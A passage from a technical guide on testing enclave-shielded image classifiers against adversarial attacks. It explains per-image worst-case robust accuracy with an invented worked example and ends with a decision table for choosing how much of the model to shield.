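| Shield depth | From no hidden layers to all of them | The two ends match the white-box and black-box controls |

A test report should list the attacker's preparation time separately, because an attacker trains a stand-in model once and then uses it for every image. It should also give accuracy on unaltered images and the settings of every attack. Testing a few quite different attacks is more informative than testing many variants of PGD.

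Reviewers also need code and a model to test. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined nine defences in 2018 spent five times as long reimplementing them as evaluating their security. A designer who can't release the hidden weights can release a second model trained the same way.

### The worst case for each image

The headline figure should be the share of images that survive every attack. Let $c_{a,i}$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ images,

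$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a c_{a,i} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{a,i}.$$

The left side counts an image as robust only if none of the attacks on it fools the model. The right side is the accuracy under the single most successful attack. This accuracy can be much higher than the left side if different attacks succeed on different images.

The following numbers are invented. A tester runs three attacks on 1,000 images:

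| Attack | Images that fooled the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stand-in | 200 | 80.0% |
| Square Attack | 180 | 82.0% |
| Substitute without features | 190 | 81.0% |

Each attack leaves at least 80% accuracy. The tester then counts how many attacks succeeded on each image:

| Attacks that succeeded | Images |
|---|---|
| Stand-in only | 140 |
| Square Attack only | 140 |
| Substitute only | 140 |
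| Exactly two | 60 |
| All three | 10 |
| None | 510 |

Only 510 images survived all three attacks, so robust accuracy is 51.0%. An attacker can reach this result by trying each attack on the local copy and sending the victim copy whichever image works. The three separate accuracies, which average 81%, are consistent with any robust accuracy from 43% (if no two attacks succeeded on the same image) to 80% (if the stand-in attack succeeded on every image that either of the others did).

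The per-image results also show that leaving the visible layers outside the enclave lowered robust accuracy by 14 points. Square Attack and the substitute use nothing from inside the model, so they serve as the black-box control. Together they succeeded on 350 of the 1,000 images, leaving robust accuracy at 65.0%. The stand-in attack, which uses the visible layers, succeeded on another 140, lowering it to 51%. The margin of error on the 51% figure is about ±3 points.

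Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-image worst case. That may be less true of shielded models, because the attacks on them use very different information. Separate results can be misleading. Gomes tested a published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, which kept 76% accuracy under FGSM, 73.5% under PGD and 73% under SPSA, but 39% under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks image by image. Some of the difference comes from AutoAttack's individual attacks being stronger.

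### Deciding what to do

The designer should choose the required robust accuracy and the acceptable gap $\Delta$ before seeing any results. In the invented example, suppose the target is 60% and $\Delta$ is 5 points. The black-box control meets the target at 65%, but the partial shield reaches only 51%, so the designer should move more layers into the enclave and test again. If the target were 70%, even a full enclave would fail unless it also limited queries.

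A query limit helps only if the model meets its target at query counts below the limit, which the tester can check on the curve of attack success against queries. Substitute models trained entirely on public data need no queries, so the tester should check their results separately.

In the table, "shield result" and "black-box control" mean the per-image worst case in each setting.

| Test result | Decision |
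|---|---|
| An attack fails its check, or the shield result is above the black-box control | Make no decision yet; improve the attacks and test again |
| The unshielded model already meets the target | Drop the shield, because the model doesn't need it |
| The shield result meets the target and is within $\Delta$ of the black-box control | Accept the shield, and test again after any change to the model |
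| The black-box control meets the target, but the shield result misses it or is more than $\Delta$ lower | Enlarge the shield, up to the whole model if necessary |
| The black-box control misses the target at the full query budget but meets it at a budget the enclave can enforce | Limit queries, then check that the shield result also meets the target |
| The black-box control misses the target even with few or no queries | Drop the defence and make the model itself more robust |
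| The shield needed to meet the target is too large or slow for the device | Drop the defence, or choose hardware that can run it |
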